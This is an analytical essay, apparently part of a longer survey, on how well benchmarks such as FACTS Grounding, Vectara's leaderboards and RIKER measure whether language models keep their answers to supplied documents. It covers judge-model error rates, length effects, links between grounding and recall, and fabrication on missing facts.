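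When prompted for one verdict on the whole answer, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 95% of the ungrounded answers, GPT-4o 94% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 73%. All three judges did better with prompts that had them check the answer sentence by sentence. Under the prompt chosen for Gemini and GPT-4o, the judge gives a label and a reason for each sentence and, where it finds support or a contradiction, an excerpt from the document. In the prompt's worked example, the document states only that apples are red and bananas are yellow, so the judge should mark "Bananas are cheaper than apples" as unsupported.

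Checking each sentence a second time didn't improve scoring overall. The judge had to confirm its verdict from the excerpt alone. With this second check, GPT-4o passed 18% of ungrounded answers instead of 32%, but it also failed 39% of grounded ones instead of 17%. Some excerpts probably left out context that was in the full document.

### Rejecting evasive answers

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, based on a research report. The answer is that wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but "it has some challenges too". The report supports this, but the user learns almost nothing about costs, suitable locations or effects on wildlife.

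FACTS Grounding has a separate eligibility check, in which three judges decide whether the answer addresses the request. An ineligible answer counts as a failure even if every claim in it is grounded. An answer is disqualified only if all three judges find a major problem, so only the worst evasions should fail. In version 1, the check lowered scores by 1% to 5% and swapped the ranks of the top two models.

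The judges weren't very good at this task. On 450 answers labeled by people, they matched the human label 67% to 70% of the time. The published error rates imply that 300 of those answers had the same label, so giving every answer that label would have been right 67% of the time. Requiring all three judges to agree before disqualifying an answer prevents many wrongful disqualifications, but it also lets more evasive answers through.

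The check also doesn't measure how much of the relevant information an answer includes. A reply that lists two of the report's six drawbacks of wind energy might pass as easily as one that lists all six. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) proposes scoring coverage as well as precision, so that a model loses marks for leaving facts out. This requires a list of the facts a complete answer should contain. Cheng and colleagues' FACTS suite has such lists, written by people in advance, for its image questions but not for its document requests.

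### Version 2

Cheng and colleagues' suite includes version 2 of the FACTS Grounding test. This version keeps the requests and the all-or-nothing rule but replaces the three judges with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and uses a slightly modified judge prompt. The two models also check eligibility.

Changing the judges can change a model's score even if its answers stay the same. In version 1, the judge Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 70.8% of the public answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 63.1% and GPT-4o passed 50.2%. Scores from version 1 therefore can't be compared with scores from version 2.

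Other researchers have changed the test further while keeping its name. *Thomson* (2026) uses the 860 public examples with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judges. *MedRiskEval* uses 219 of the medical examples, all with documents under 5,000 tokens, and reports the share of supported sentences. An answer with 19 supported sentences and one unsupported sentence would score 95% by that measure but fail the original test.

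### The effect of answer length

The all-or-nothing rule makes long answers much more likely to fail than short ones. If each claim has the same probability *p* of being supported, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims passes with probability *p*ⁿ. The table shows this probability when *p* is 0.98, so that one claim in 50 is unsupported on average.

| Claims in the answer | Probability that all are supported |
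|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.36 |

Two models with the same error rate per claim could therefore score 82 and 36 because one writes short answers and the other writes long ones. To pass 90% of the time on answers with 50 claims, a model could get only about one claim in 475 wrong.

Real errors aren't independent. A model that misreads one row of data in a source may make three wrong claims about it and none elsewhere. For the same average error rate, this clustering leaves more answers free of errors, so pass rates would be higher than in the table. But answers with more claims would still pass less often, because each additional claim is another chance to fail.

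Judges' mistakes add to the problem. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of supported sentences, again independently, it will fail 26% of fully grounded 30-sentence answers. *C2-Faith* (2026), which tests judges on chains of reasoning, found a similar pattern. GPT-4.1 flagged 11.4% of correct steps when it judged them individually, but reported an error in 54.9% of error-free chains. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, the figures were 10.4% and 40.4%. These judges checked reasoning rather than comparing an answer with a document, so the rates may not carry over to FACTS Grounding.

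The strict rule still suits some uses. In a summary of a clinical trial, one wrong dose is a serious error even if the other 49 claims are correct. For comparing models, though, the pass rate should come with the average number of claims and the share that are supported. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether a model with a low score makes errors more often or just makes more claims.

### How accurate the judges are

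Jacovi et al. and Cheng et al. both chose their judges by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the grounded label and one for the ungrounded label. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of answers with that label that the judge finds and the share of times it is right when it assigns the label. A judge that passes nearly everything gets a low macro-F1. With one prompt, GPT-4o agreed with people on 84% of answers but passed 98% of the ungrounded ones, and its macro-F1 was 47.

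The chosen judges in version 1 scored about 70 (from 69.7 to 71.5), and those in version 2 scored about 65. These scores are not directly comparable because the two versions used different sets of labelled answers. On the newer set of 320 answers, GPT-4o with its old prompt scored 59.7, lower than the version 2 judges.

The GPT-4o judge from version 1, which had a macro-F1 of 70, passed 32.3% of ungrounded answers (its false positive rate) and failed 17.2% of grounded answers (its false negative rate). The counts below are calculated from these percentages and are approximate. They add up to 406, slightly more than the 402 answers that Jacovi and colleagues report.

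| Human label | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 285 | 59 |
| Ungrounded | 20 | 42 |

Of the answers this judge passed, 93% were grounded, though 85% of all the answers were grounded to begin with. It failed 101 answers, 59 of which were grounded, so a developer who used it to block ungrounded answers would block more grounded answers than ungrounded ones.

These errors also distort a model's overall score. If *t* is the true share of grounded answers, the judge passes 82.8% of that share and 32.3% of the rest:

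measured score = 0.828 × *t* + 0.323 × (1 − *t*)

A model with a true rate of 70% gets a measured score of about 68, and one with a true rate of 90% gets about 78. The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two models from 20 points to about 10. Under this formula, no model can score below 32 or above 83.

Solving the formula for the true rate gives an estimate whose accuracy depends on the accuracy of the error rates. The false positive rate was measured on about 62 ungrounded answers, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 22% to 45%. For a measured score of 50, the corrected estimate is 35%, but it ranges from 13% to 46% across that interval. High scores are less sensitive to the false positive rate because they involve fewer ungrounded answers.

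The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model, and the version 2 scores give good reason to doubt this. Cheng and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the 68 ungrounded answers in the labelled set and GPT-5 passed 22. At those rates, a model that never gave a grounded answer would score about 42, yet OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2 and o4-mini 29.3. The eligibility check may explain part of the difference, but in version 1 it lowered scores by only a few points.

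The judges probably caught a larger share of the ungrounded answers from these two models, possibly because those answers each contained more unsupported claims. If a judge detects half of all unsupported claims, an answer with one such claim has a 50% chance of passing, but an answer with four has a 6% chance. In that case, the judge's error rate depends on the model it is judging, so a single correction won't work for all models.

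Judges may also favour their own answers. Jacovi and colleagues found that the models in version 1 rated their own answers 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. The top two models were only 0.7 points apart, so this preference could change their order. Averaging over several judges reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Version 2 has judges from Google and OpenAI but none from Anthropic or xAI, which could put Anthropic's and xAI's models at a disadvantage if judges also favour other models from their own developer.

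### Ranking models and certifying answers

Errors that affect all models equally would compress the scores but leave the models in the right order. FACTS Grounding can therefore give a reasonable ranking when the gap between two models is large, the judges are the same and the answers are of similar length. In version 1, combining the three judges' rankings gave the same order as the average scores. Gaps of a point or two are too small to interpret because the scores have 95% intervals of about two points either way.

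A score of 74 doesn't mean that 74% of a model's answers are grounded, even on this test. The score depends on the task as well as the judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2 on version 2, so about a quarter of its answers failed. Hobbs and Hinson report that the same model had a hallucination rate of only 7.0% on a summarisation test run by the company Vectara, which also checks answers against the source. A hospital or law firm can't tell from either figure how often the model will add unsupported claims when it answers questions about their own documents.

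Agreement between judge models doesn't prove that their verdict on a single answer is right either, because the models can make the same mistakes. In Pham and colleagues' study, all three judge models agreed on 79.2% of reasoning steps. An organisation that needs a reliable estimate of how often its own system's answers are grounded still has to have people label a random sample of them. If they found 180 of 200 answers grounded, the true rate would probably be within about four percentage points of 90%, provided their labels were right.

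## Whether grounding and factual knowledge are separate abilities

Background knowledge helps a model understand a document, so a model that knows more might ground its answers better. But it could also add more facts from memory that the document doesn't support. Cheng and colleagues' suite allows a rough check, because it scores the same 15 models on both FACTS Grounding and 2,104 closed-book questions, which test recall. Examples of these questions are what the boiling point of triphosgene is and who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*.

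The scores below are from December 2025. The last column shows how often a model declined to answer a recall question.

| Model | Grounding | Rank | Recall | Rank | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 1 | 63.2 | 2 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 2 | 30.7 | 9 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 3 | 55.8 | 5 | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 4 | 76.4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 5 | 30.6 | 10 | 14.0% |
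| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 6 | 29.0 | 11 | 31.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 7 | 16.0 | 14 | 67.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 8 | 20.4 | 13 | 45.1% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 9 | 33.2 | 8 | 29.9% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 10 | 58.6 | 3 | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 11 | 43.2 | 7 | 11.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 12 | 51.5 | 6 | 3.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 13 | 15.8 | 15 | 14.4% |
| o3 | 36.2 | 14 | 57.1 | 4 | 1.9% |
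| o4-mini | 29.3 | 15 | 20.5 | 12 | 10.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro scores 13 points higher on recall than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but five points lower on grounding. The 95% intervals for the two grounding scores don't overlap, so the drop probably isn't due to chance in which requests were chosen. OpenAI's o3 has the fourth-best recall and the second-worst grounding. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's recall score is about half of o3's, but its grounding score is 26 points higher.

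Other pairs of models score almost the same on one test and very differently on the other. GPT-5 and o3 differ by about one point on recall and 33 on grounding. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro differ by about one point on grounding and 46 on recall.

Spearman's rank correlation summarises how far the two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Cheng and colleagues don't report it, but it is easy to calculate from their scores. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models, then

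ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 402, so ρ is 1 − 2,412/3,360, or about 0.28. This is a weak positive relation, and 15 models are too few to measure it well. The 95% interval is roughly −0.3 to 0.7, and leaving out only o3 raises ρ to 0.41.

For comparison, the suite's image questions require a model both to read a picture and to know something about what it shows. By the same calculation, scores on them have a rank correlation of 0.54 with grounding and 0.54 with recall. So tests that call on some of the same abilities can show a moderate correlation even in this small group of models.

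Two later Google model cards, which are short public summaries of a model and its test results, don't include the separate test scores needed to update the comparison. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* (March 2026) gives only the average over the four FACTS tests, and its *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (May 2026) gives no FACTS score.

The March card contains a hint of the same separation. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 43.3% on SimpleQA Verified, another closed-book test, against 28.1% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. But its FACTS average was lower (40.6% against 50.4%). Unless its FACTS recall score fell while its SimpleQA score rose, its scores on grounding, image questions and search must have fallen by at least 13 points on average. The card doesn't show which of them fell.

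According to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation*, the company itself computed the FACTS results for every model listed. GPT-5 mini averages 33.7% there and 45.9% in the December table, so scores from the two publications may not be comparable.

### Other explanations for the weak relation

The four best grounding scores belong to models from Google and OpenAI, and two of these models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, are also the judges. If a judge favoured its own answers as much as the version 1 judges did in Jacovi and colleagues' study, its average would rise by less than two points, but fourth place is seven points ahead of fifth. Favouritism towards a company's own models also does not explain why OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini came last.

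The recall test also uses a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as its grader. Cheng and colleagues compared this grader with a panel that also included o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking stayed the same. If Google's judges favoured Google's models on both tests, that would inflate the correlation between the two columns. Without the three Google models, the correlation falls from 0.28 to −0.02.

The choice of judges still matters for close comparisons. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, apparently with the version 1 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2% with the new judges on the same requests. The difference of almost 14 points is more than twice the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so a third set of judges might well reverse their order.

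Answer length is a bigger problem for that pair. The all-or-nothing rule penalises long grounding answers, while recall answers are only a name or a number. Suppose two models make errors independently at the same rate per claim, and the judges are always right. If their pass rates are *a* and *b*, the second model must write ln *b* / ln *a* times as many claims as the first.

| Comparison | Pass rates | Claims needed to explain the gap |
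|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.0 and 74.2 | 1.2 times as many from Gemini 3 Pro |
| o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 36.2 and 61.8 | 2.1 times as many from o3 |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 36.2 and 69.6 | 2.8 times as many from o3 |

A slightly wordier style could therefore explain the whole difference between the two Gemini models. Wordiness is a less likely explanation for o3, which would have to make nearly three times as many claims as GPT-5. The published scores don't include claim counts, so the table isn't enough to test this explanation.

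The 15 models also come from only four companies. Models from the same company often share training data and methods, so the table contains fewer than 15 independent observations and the interval above is too narrow. But differences between companies don't seem to explain the low correlation, because it is also low (−0.03) among OpenAI's six models alone.

The recall questions are unusually hard. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that many users had shown an interest in, favoured the least frequent topics, and then kept only those that five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had all answered wrongly. Every answer had to appear in Wikipedia, so it was probably in the models' training data. The scores still range from 16 to 76, so the selection hasn't hidden a relation between recall and grounding by narrowing the range of scores. But the selection does limit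 what the scores measure. Knowing Kevin Abstract's home town, the answer to another of the questions, is unlikely to help a model read an annual report, while ordinary knowledge of accounting would.

Recall scores also depend on how readily a model guesses, because declining to answer counts the same as a wrong answer. GPT-5 mini declined two thirds of the questions but was right on 49.6% of those it answered, a slightly higher rate than GPT-5.1's. Ranking the models by accuracy on the questions they attempted gives a correlation with grounding of 0.34, so guessing doesn't explain much either. This measure is also flawed, because the models are scored on different questions, depending on which ones they attempted.

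The choice of models probably matters more. All 15 were commercial models from leading companies, and most were less than a year old. Much weaker models would presumably do badly on both tests, so adding them would raise the correlation. The table therefore supports only the conclusion that, among the leading models of late 2025, recall of obscure facts was a poor guide to grounding. Knowledge could still affect grounding, because it helps a model read a document but also makes the model more likely to add outside information, and these two effects could cancel out.

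### Why some reasoning models score low

A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before giving a final answer. OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, had the lowest scores (61.7 and 62.0) when Jacovi and colleagues published version 1 of FACTS Grounding in January 2025. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 78.8.

In the version 1 results, the judges marked the two o1 models down because they found unsupported claims in the answers. The low scores weren't due to a single judge, since all three put these models at the bottom on both the public and the private requests. Evasive answers weren't the reason either, since disqualifying answers that didn't address the request lowered the o1 models' scores by only about half a point each, compared with nearly three points for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

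In December 2025, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini again ranked last, under different judges. Reasoning by itself can't be the cause, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 also reason before they answer and are among the top four. GPT-4.1, which doesn't, scored only 45.6.

Vectara's summarisation leaderboards give mixed evidence. They report the share of a model's summaries that contain material the source doesn't support. Vectara sells retrieval software and a hallucination detector, so it has a commercial interest, and one of its own models was near the top of the August 2025 ranking preserved by Ecosyste.ms. On this older leaderboard, the reasoning model o3-mini-high had the lowest rate of any OpenAI model, 0.795%, against 1.49% for GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. o3-mini-high's summaries averaged 80 words,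 which left little room for errors.

Vectara has since replaced that test with a harder one that uses a private set of articles. DEV.co's *Hallucination Leaderboard* reports that the set has more than 7,700 articles of 50 to 24,000 words and that Vectara's commercial detector does the scoring.

The reasoning models look worse here. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026*, which relies on another company's analysis of Vectara's data, gives hallucination rates of 5.3% for DeepSeek V3.2 and 11.3% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, and 5.8% for Grok 3 and 20.2% for Grok 4 Fast with reasoning. However, the models in each pair differ in more than whether they reason. CodingFleet advises switching reasoning off for summaries and suggests that long chains of reasoning drift away from the source, but the figures don't test that explanation.

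By contrast, another Vectara project found no general penalty for reasoning models in its test. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* explains that the limits of existing detectors led researchers to build FaithJudge, a judge model that sees examples of hallucinations labelled by people. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives hallucination rates of 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9.78% for a May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, both reasoning models, against 15.85% for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3-mini-high was at 12.52%, close to GPT-4.1 at 11.94%.

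The closest thing to a controlled test is *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations in which models have to cite their sources. It found that reasoning reduced hallucinations, although more reasoning didn't necessarily reduce them further. This counts against the idea that reasoning generally leads models away from their evidence. But the models had to find or recall their own sources, so the result may not apply to models that are given a document.

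Training may also be a cause, since reinforcement learning that mainly rewards correct final answers could teach a model to use whatever it knows and rarely decline to answer. Fan and colleagues cite Song and colleagues, who warned in 2025 that reinforcement fine-tuning can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. o3 fits this description. It declined only 1.9% of the recall questions, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also declined 1.9%, and it has the best grounding score in the table. Readiness to answer is therefore not enough to cause poor grounding, and the specific reason for o3's low score remains unknown.

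### Grounding and following instructions

Perhaps o3 reads documents well but doesn't limit its answers to them. Fan and colleagues argue more generally that tests based on a supplied document are "tightly entangled with instruction-following ability", because a model must follow the instruction to use only that document. Such tests may therefore be a poor measure of how prone a model is to hallucinate.

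Fan and colleagues' objection follows from their definition, which counts a claim as a hallucination only if neither the context nor the model's parametric knowledge supports it. Under this definition, a true fact that a model adds from memory would breach its instructions but would not be a hallucination. FACTS Grounding fails an answer for including such a fact, just as it would for including an invented one.

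Some of the test's requests show how grounding and factual knowledge can get mixed up. In one, the document compares economic systems in about 900 tokens, and the user asks "which famous economists are mentioned?" The instructions require the model to use only the document, but also to write headed sections, each with an explanation in exactly three bullet points. If the document gives little more than an economist's name, a model can't easily write three supported bullets about him, so it has to break the format rule, repeat itself or add something from memory.

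Jacovi and colleagues treat following the instruction to answer only from the supplied text as part of the task. This makes sense when the user needs to know what a particular text, such as a contract, says, because it makes no difference to that user whether the model misread the text or ignored the instruction.

The cause of the errors matters to the developer, who has to fix them, and to anyone who uses the score to compare abilities. If o3 mostly added true facts from memory, its score of 36.2 would mean that it recalls facts well but follows instructions poorly. If it mostly misread the documents, the same score would mean that it reads poorly. Some judges label each sentence, which would help a little in telling these apart. A sentence that contradicts the document suggests misreading, although it can also come from a true fact in memory. But the final score doesn't include these labels.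 The objection is therefore right that the score can't identify the cause, though the test still measures something users need, as the reply argues.

An experiment could separate the causes by giving each model three versions of a task. The first uses a real document and tells the model to rely on nothing else. The second replaces the document's names, events and figures with invented ones, so that the model has no relevant facts in memory. The third also uses an invented document, but tells the model to answer only from section 2, even though section 3 contains relevant facts too. A model that uses section 3 is ignoring a limit on its sources for reasons unrelated to its parametric knowledge.

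| Main cause of failure | Real document | Invented document | Section 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model ignores limits | Adds facts from memory, many of them true | Few unsupported claims | Uses facts from section 3 |
| The model misreads or makes things up | Unsupported claims, mostly false | About as many as before | Keeps to section 2 but gets it wrong |

People would need to label a sample of the claims as supported or unsupported and, for the real documents, also as true or false. Reporting the share of unsupported claims, along with the number of claims per answer, would keep long answers from distorting the comparison. Running the same model with reasoning on and off would also test CodingFleet's explanation.

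To find out whether knowledge itself affects grounding, researchers would need to change what a model knows. They could train one copy of a model on extra facts about a group of towns, then test it and the original on documents about those towns. If the trained copy recalled more facts but grounded its answers equally well, the two abilities would be separate in a stronger sense than the FACTS table can show. If it started adding remembered facts to its answers, knowledge would be making grounding harder.

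The experiment would need a second copy of the model trained on the same amount of text about something else. Without it, researchers might mistake a side effect of the training for an effect of the knowledge. For example, a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, cited by Fan and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on unfamiliar material could make models less factual.

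## Why information-seeking questions are hard to answer from sources

An information-seeking question is one asked by someone who wants the answer and doesn't already have it. People who ask such questions in ordinary life usually don't know what the sources contain, so they have no guarantee that the answer is there. In the FACTS Grounding test, however, every request comes with a document that can answer it.

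Many of the questions researchers use to test models came about differently. For SQuAD, a question set Stanford researchers released in 2016, paid workers read a paragraph from Wikipedia and wrote questions that could be answered with a phrase from it. A worker looking at the Harrison document might write, "When did *Wonderwall Music* come out?" The question repeats the document's words, and the document is certain to contain an answer.

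Google's Natural Questions (2019) starts with queries that people had typed into Google Search. Annotators looked for the answer on a Wikipedia page and noted if the page didn't contain one. For TyDi QA (2020), which covers 11 languages, people saw only the opening words of an article and asked something they wanted to know that those words didn't tell them.

SQuAD 2.0 later added questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. But the people who wrote them could still see the paragraph, and they tried to make the questions look answerable. These questions test whether a model can tell that a question only looks answerable. They are less useful for learning how people word questions when they haven't seen the source, or how often the source doesn't answer them.

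### What the asker doesn't know

Someone who asks a question without knowing the answer will have trouble noticing a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai could tell that all three were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn, but a stranger who asked once would have seen only one plausible date.

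The asker also doesn't know how the source words the answer. Someone might ask when "the quiet Beatle" first went solo, but the Harrison document contains neither "quiet" nor "Beatle". The source may be less specific than the question, too. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) took from a medical database 3,444 facts about which diseases a drug treats or could make worse, then checked Wikipedia and summaries of medical papers for each drug. These texts named the exact disease for 22.5% of the facts and only a broader family of diseases for another 13.3%.

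Short queries often have more than one meaning. One of the recall questions in Cheng and colleagues' suite is just "cristian mijares record". Mijares is a boxer, so the expected answer is 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. A model with no information about him might interpret "record" as an album.

Sometimes no source has the answer, and few people publish pages explaining that something is unknown. A search therefore tends to return pages about the topic that don't indicate that the question can't be answered. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "abstention evidence" for retrieved text that indicates a question is flawed or unanswerable. To add more of this evidence to a search collection, the researchers had a model write documents on topics such as missing historical records and a lack of scientific consensus.

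### False premises and partial answers

A question can also assume something false. Suppose a visitor asks an assistant two questions about a museum, and its only source is this invented notice:

> The Harbour Museum opened in 1987 and is closed on Mondays. Adults pay £8, and children under 12 enter free. The museum café shut for good in 2023.

| Question | Grounded reply | Ungrounded reply |
|---|---|---|
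| What time does the café open on Sundays? | The café has no opening time, because the notice says it shut for good in 2023. | The café opens at 10 a.m. on Sundays. |
| What will two adults and a 14-year-old pay, and is there parking? | The two adults will pay £16. The notice gives no price for a 14-year-old and doesn't mention parking. | They will pay £24, and they can park behind the museum. |

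The first question assumes that the café still exists. The ungrounded reply invents a time and confirms the false premise. A more careful reply, "The notice doesn't give Sunday hours for the café", passes the grounding test, but the visitor may still turn up expecting lunch. A good answer to a false-premise question has to address the assumption, and checking the answer's individual claims can easily miss a failure to do so.

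If the notice left out the café, a grounded reply could say only that the notice doesn't mention one. A model whose training text included the closure could correct the visitor only by going outside the source, which FACTS Grounding would count as a fault.

The notice answers only part of the second question. The price of £24 counts the 14-year-old as an adult, and a lenient annotator might accept that because the notice offers teenagers no discount. But the museum could have a student price that the notice omits. The parking information is made up. Refusing the whole request would also be a poor reply, because the visitor would not get the £16 figure, which the notice supports.

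*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites large evaluations in which even leading models did not reliably abstain when questions had false premises, lacked context or were underspecified. Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably solved the problem.

### Relevant passages that don't contain the answer

A passage can be relevant to a question without helping to answer it. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) describes passages that name the right people, places and events but lack the one fact needed for the answer. Search systems can easily return such passages because they rank mostly by relevance.

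In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) formally define a question *Q* as having sufficient context *C* if some answer *A′* is plausible given the information in *C*. For a question about someone's birthplace, for example, a plausible answer has to be a place. Rashkin and colleagues' framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, tests whether a source supports a given answer. Checking for sufficient context doesn't require an answer, so a system can do it before the model writes anything.

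A context can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. The faulty Harrison document is sufficient for the question about the release date because it gives a date. Contexts that are incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory are insufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient.

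Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each pair of question and context so that they could apply the definition at scale. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 examples. They tested several models on FreshQA, which has time-sensitive questions, and on HotPotQA and Musique, which require a model to combine facts from different passages. Musique supplies its own passages, but 55.4% of the questions sampled from it still had insufficient context.

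When the context was insufficient, the leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time. In much of the remainder, they answered wrongly instead of abstaining. Wrong answers also usually outnumbered abstentions when the context was sufficient, so better retrieval alone would not have removed them.

Many of the correct answers probably came from the model's memory. One question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The passages named the actresses but not their roles in the series, so the model had to supply the role itself. Other correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. Both kinds of answer are correct but ungrounded, like "November 1968" in the Harrison example.

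The models also abstained less once they received passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident. These figures are weak evidence for that, because the passages often contained the answer, and retrieval is meant to reduce abstentions in those cases. Gemini's rate could also only fall, since it had declined every question without passages. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* cites a more direct comparison from 2025, in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no context to 66.1% with insufficient context.

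Rayeed and colleagues tested which kind of insufficient passage leads a model to guess. One question asks which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, an inherited form of high blood fats, but a passage might mention only hyperlipidemia, the broader category. The models chose from five diseases, drawn where possible from the same part of the disease classification, or picked "Not enough information to tell". The table compares passages that named only the broader category with passages that named neither the disease nor its category.

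| Model | Page names | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Neither | 13.8% | 2.5% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Family only | 26.5% | 18.1% | 55.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Neither | 30.6% | 24.4% | 45.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Family only | 37.2% | 44.7% | 18.1% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Neither | 15.0% | 10.0% | 75.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | Family only | 30.2% | 26.5% | 43.3% |

All three models declined to answer much less often when the page named the family. Some of the gap is due to differences between the questions, because the models also guessed more on the family-only questions when they had no page. Adjusting for this reduces the effect to 13.8 percentage points.

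A second experiment removed the problem by keeping the questions the same. Rayeed and colleagues took 130 pages that named the exact disease and made two versions of each, one with the disease's name replaced by that of its family and one with every sentence mentioning the disease deleted. The models declined to answer 17.4 percentage points less often with the family name than with the sentences deleted, so the family name itself prompted the guesses. Telling the models in the prompt to decline when a page named only a broad category didn't stop the guessing, and neither did moving to a model with 14 billion parameters.

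These results also count against Joren and colleagues' explanation, at least for these models. The three models declined more often with either kind of page than with no page, by 28.5 points when the page named neither the disease nor its family and by about 15 points when it named the family. So context didn't make the models guess more than they did from memory, but they guessed more when the page named only the family than when it gave no clue. The models are small and no longer new, and the list of options may have made them guess more. When Rayeed and colleagues asked some of the questions without options, no model gave the exact disease from a page that named only the family.

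### Facts missing from long documents

This problem is harder when a user has a large set of files, because nobody can easily check that a fact is absent from hundreds of pages. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) of Kamiwaza AI introduced RIKER, a test that includes such cases. Roig first fills a database with invented facts about landlords, tenants and employees, then uses templates to turn the facts into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The database contains every correct answer, so software can score the replies without a judge model.

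About a tenth of RIKER's questions ask for something the documents don't contain. Some name a person the documents never mention. Others ask about an optional item that a lease doesn't include, such as a pet deposit. The correct reply is "unknown" or "not applicable", and RIKER counts any specific answer as a fabrication.

A model that is good at finding facts can still fabricate answers when the facts are missing. In a larger run with 128,000 tokens of documents, the open-weight model GLM-4.5 correctly answered 96.7% of the questions about facts that were present and fabricated answers to 2.1% of those about missing facts. DeepSeek-V3.1 was almost as good at finding facts, at 95.1%, but its fabrication rate was 17.3%. The two models would score nearly the same on a test that covered only facts in the documents.

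Roig also reports that most models fabricate more as the context grows, but the first study's own results don't support this. Of the 11 models tested at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, only four had a higher fabrication rate at 200,000 than at 32,000. GLM-4.6 had the largest increase, from 10.2% at 32,000 tokens to 22.9% at 128,000 and 78.6% at 200,000. The 32,000-token test seems to have had just 11 questions about missing facts, repeated eight times, so its rates are unreliable.

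A second study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), gives better evidence because it used many more questions. It tested 35 open-weight models. With 32,000 tokens of context, the lowest fabrication rate was 1.19%, but strong models more often had rates of 5% to 7%. Rates nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and every model exceeded 10% at 200,000.

Even this comparison isn't entirely fair, because many models can't take in the longer contexts. Only 26 of the 35 models were tested at the middle length, and only 11 at the longest. GLM 4.5, which fabricated less than 2% of the time at 32,000 tokens, was not among the 11. Fabrication probably rises with length, but comparing the lowest rates at each length exaggerates the increase. The documents may also contribute to fabrication. When a question names a tenant who isn't in them, the context still contains dozens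 of similar leases, each with a rent that the model could report by mistake.

Roig's second study also gives reason to question the common advice to set temperature to zero for factual work, as many businesses do. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in roughly 60% of cases, but higher settings reduced fabrication for most models.

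### The incentive to guess

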